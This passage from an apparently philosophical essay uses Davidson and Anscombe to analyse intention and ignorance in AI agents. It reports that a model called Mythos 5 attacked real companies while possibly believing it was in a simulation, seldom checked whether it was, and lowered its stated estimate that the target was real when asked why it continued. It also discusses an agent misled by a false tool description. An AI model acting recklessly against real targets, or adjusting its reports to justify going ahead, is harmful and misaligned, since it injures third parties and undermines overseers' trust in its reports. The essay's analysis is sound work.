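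However, the signs may not have been independent, since a realistic simulation would produce many of them at once. If so, the model needed a test that a simulation would probably fail, but Anthropic found that the model never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation. The third model, an internal research model, did run tests but still wrongly concluded that it had reached a replica of the whole internet. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic saw this as encouraging, but when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases.

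If Mythos 5 believed that everything was simulated, it did not attack real companies intentionally. But it is not clear that it believed this. Anthropic found weak signs of unexpressed doubts in its activations. In replays, stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that it might be real, but did not clearly make it less likely to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement that the site was real stopped it from releasing the software there in every replay, and even then it looked for a simulated way to release it in 22 per cent of them.

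Researchers also asked the model for the probability that its target was real. One answer was 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent, or less, and continued.

Suppose a man practises with his sword on a curtain, thinking there is one chance in twenty that somebody is behind it. If he kills someone, he has not done so intentionally, but he can hardly claim ignorance. He knew he was doing something that might kill a person, which was a true description of his action. Mythos 5 may similarly have known that it was doing something that might harm real companies, without knowing that it was harming them. Anthropic calls the model's behaviour reckless, and recklessness requires only this kind of knowledge.

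### When a tool's description is false

The statement that there was no internet access falsely described the models' surroundings. A tool's description can also be false. Suppose an agent reads that "archive_file" moves a file to the archive, but the program deletes it. The agent calls the tool on last year's accounts.

Hamlet was right that he was killing someone but wrong about whom. This agent is wrong about what kind of thing it is doing, like a nurse who injects a patient from a mislabeled bottle. It knows that it is calling archive_file, but it cannot know that it is archiving the accounts, because it is deleting them. Its know-how came from the tool's description, which was wrong. At most, the agent is *trying* to archive the accounts, and it deletes them unintentionally. Davidson would still count the deletion as something the agent did, provided that it made the call intentionally.

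Anscombe's remark that the mistake is in the performance does not fit this case. Suppose her shopper picked up a packet labelled "butter" that contained margarine. He picked up the packet he meant to, and his mistake was believing the label. Likewise, the agent wrote the call it meant to write, and its mistake was in its judgement about the tool.

The agent could have discovered what the tool does by checking the archive after the call, but by then the accounts would already have been deleted. Rereading the description would not have helped, and neither would looking in the original folder, where the accounts would be missing whether the tool had archived or deleted them. A safer method would be to try the tool first on a file that nobody needs and then check the archive, though even this would not expose a tool that deletes only large files.

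Nobody can test everything in this way. A nurse who analysed the contents of every bottle would have no time for her patients, and we do not blame her for trusting a label she had no reason to doubt. Nor do we blame the agent the first time it calls archive_file. But if it had already found the archive empty after an earlier call, it would have had the evidence it needed. It would still be deleting the accounts unintentionally, but the tool's description would no longer be solely to blame.
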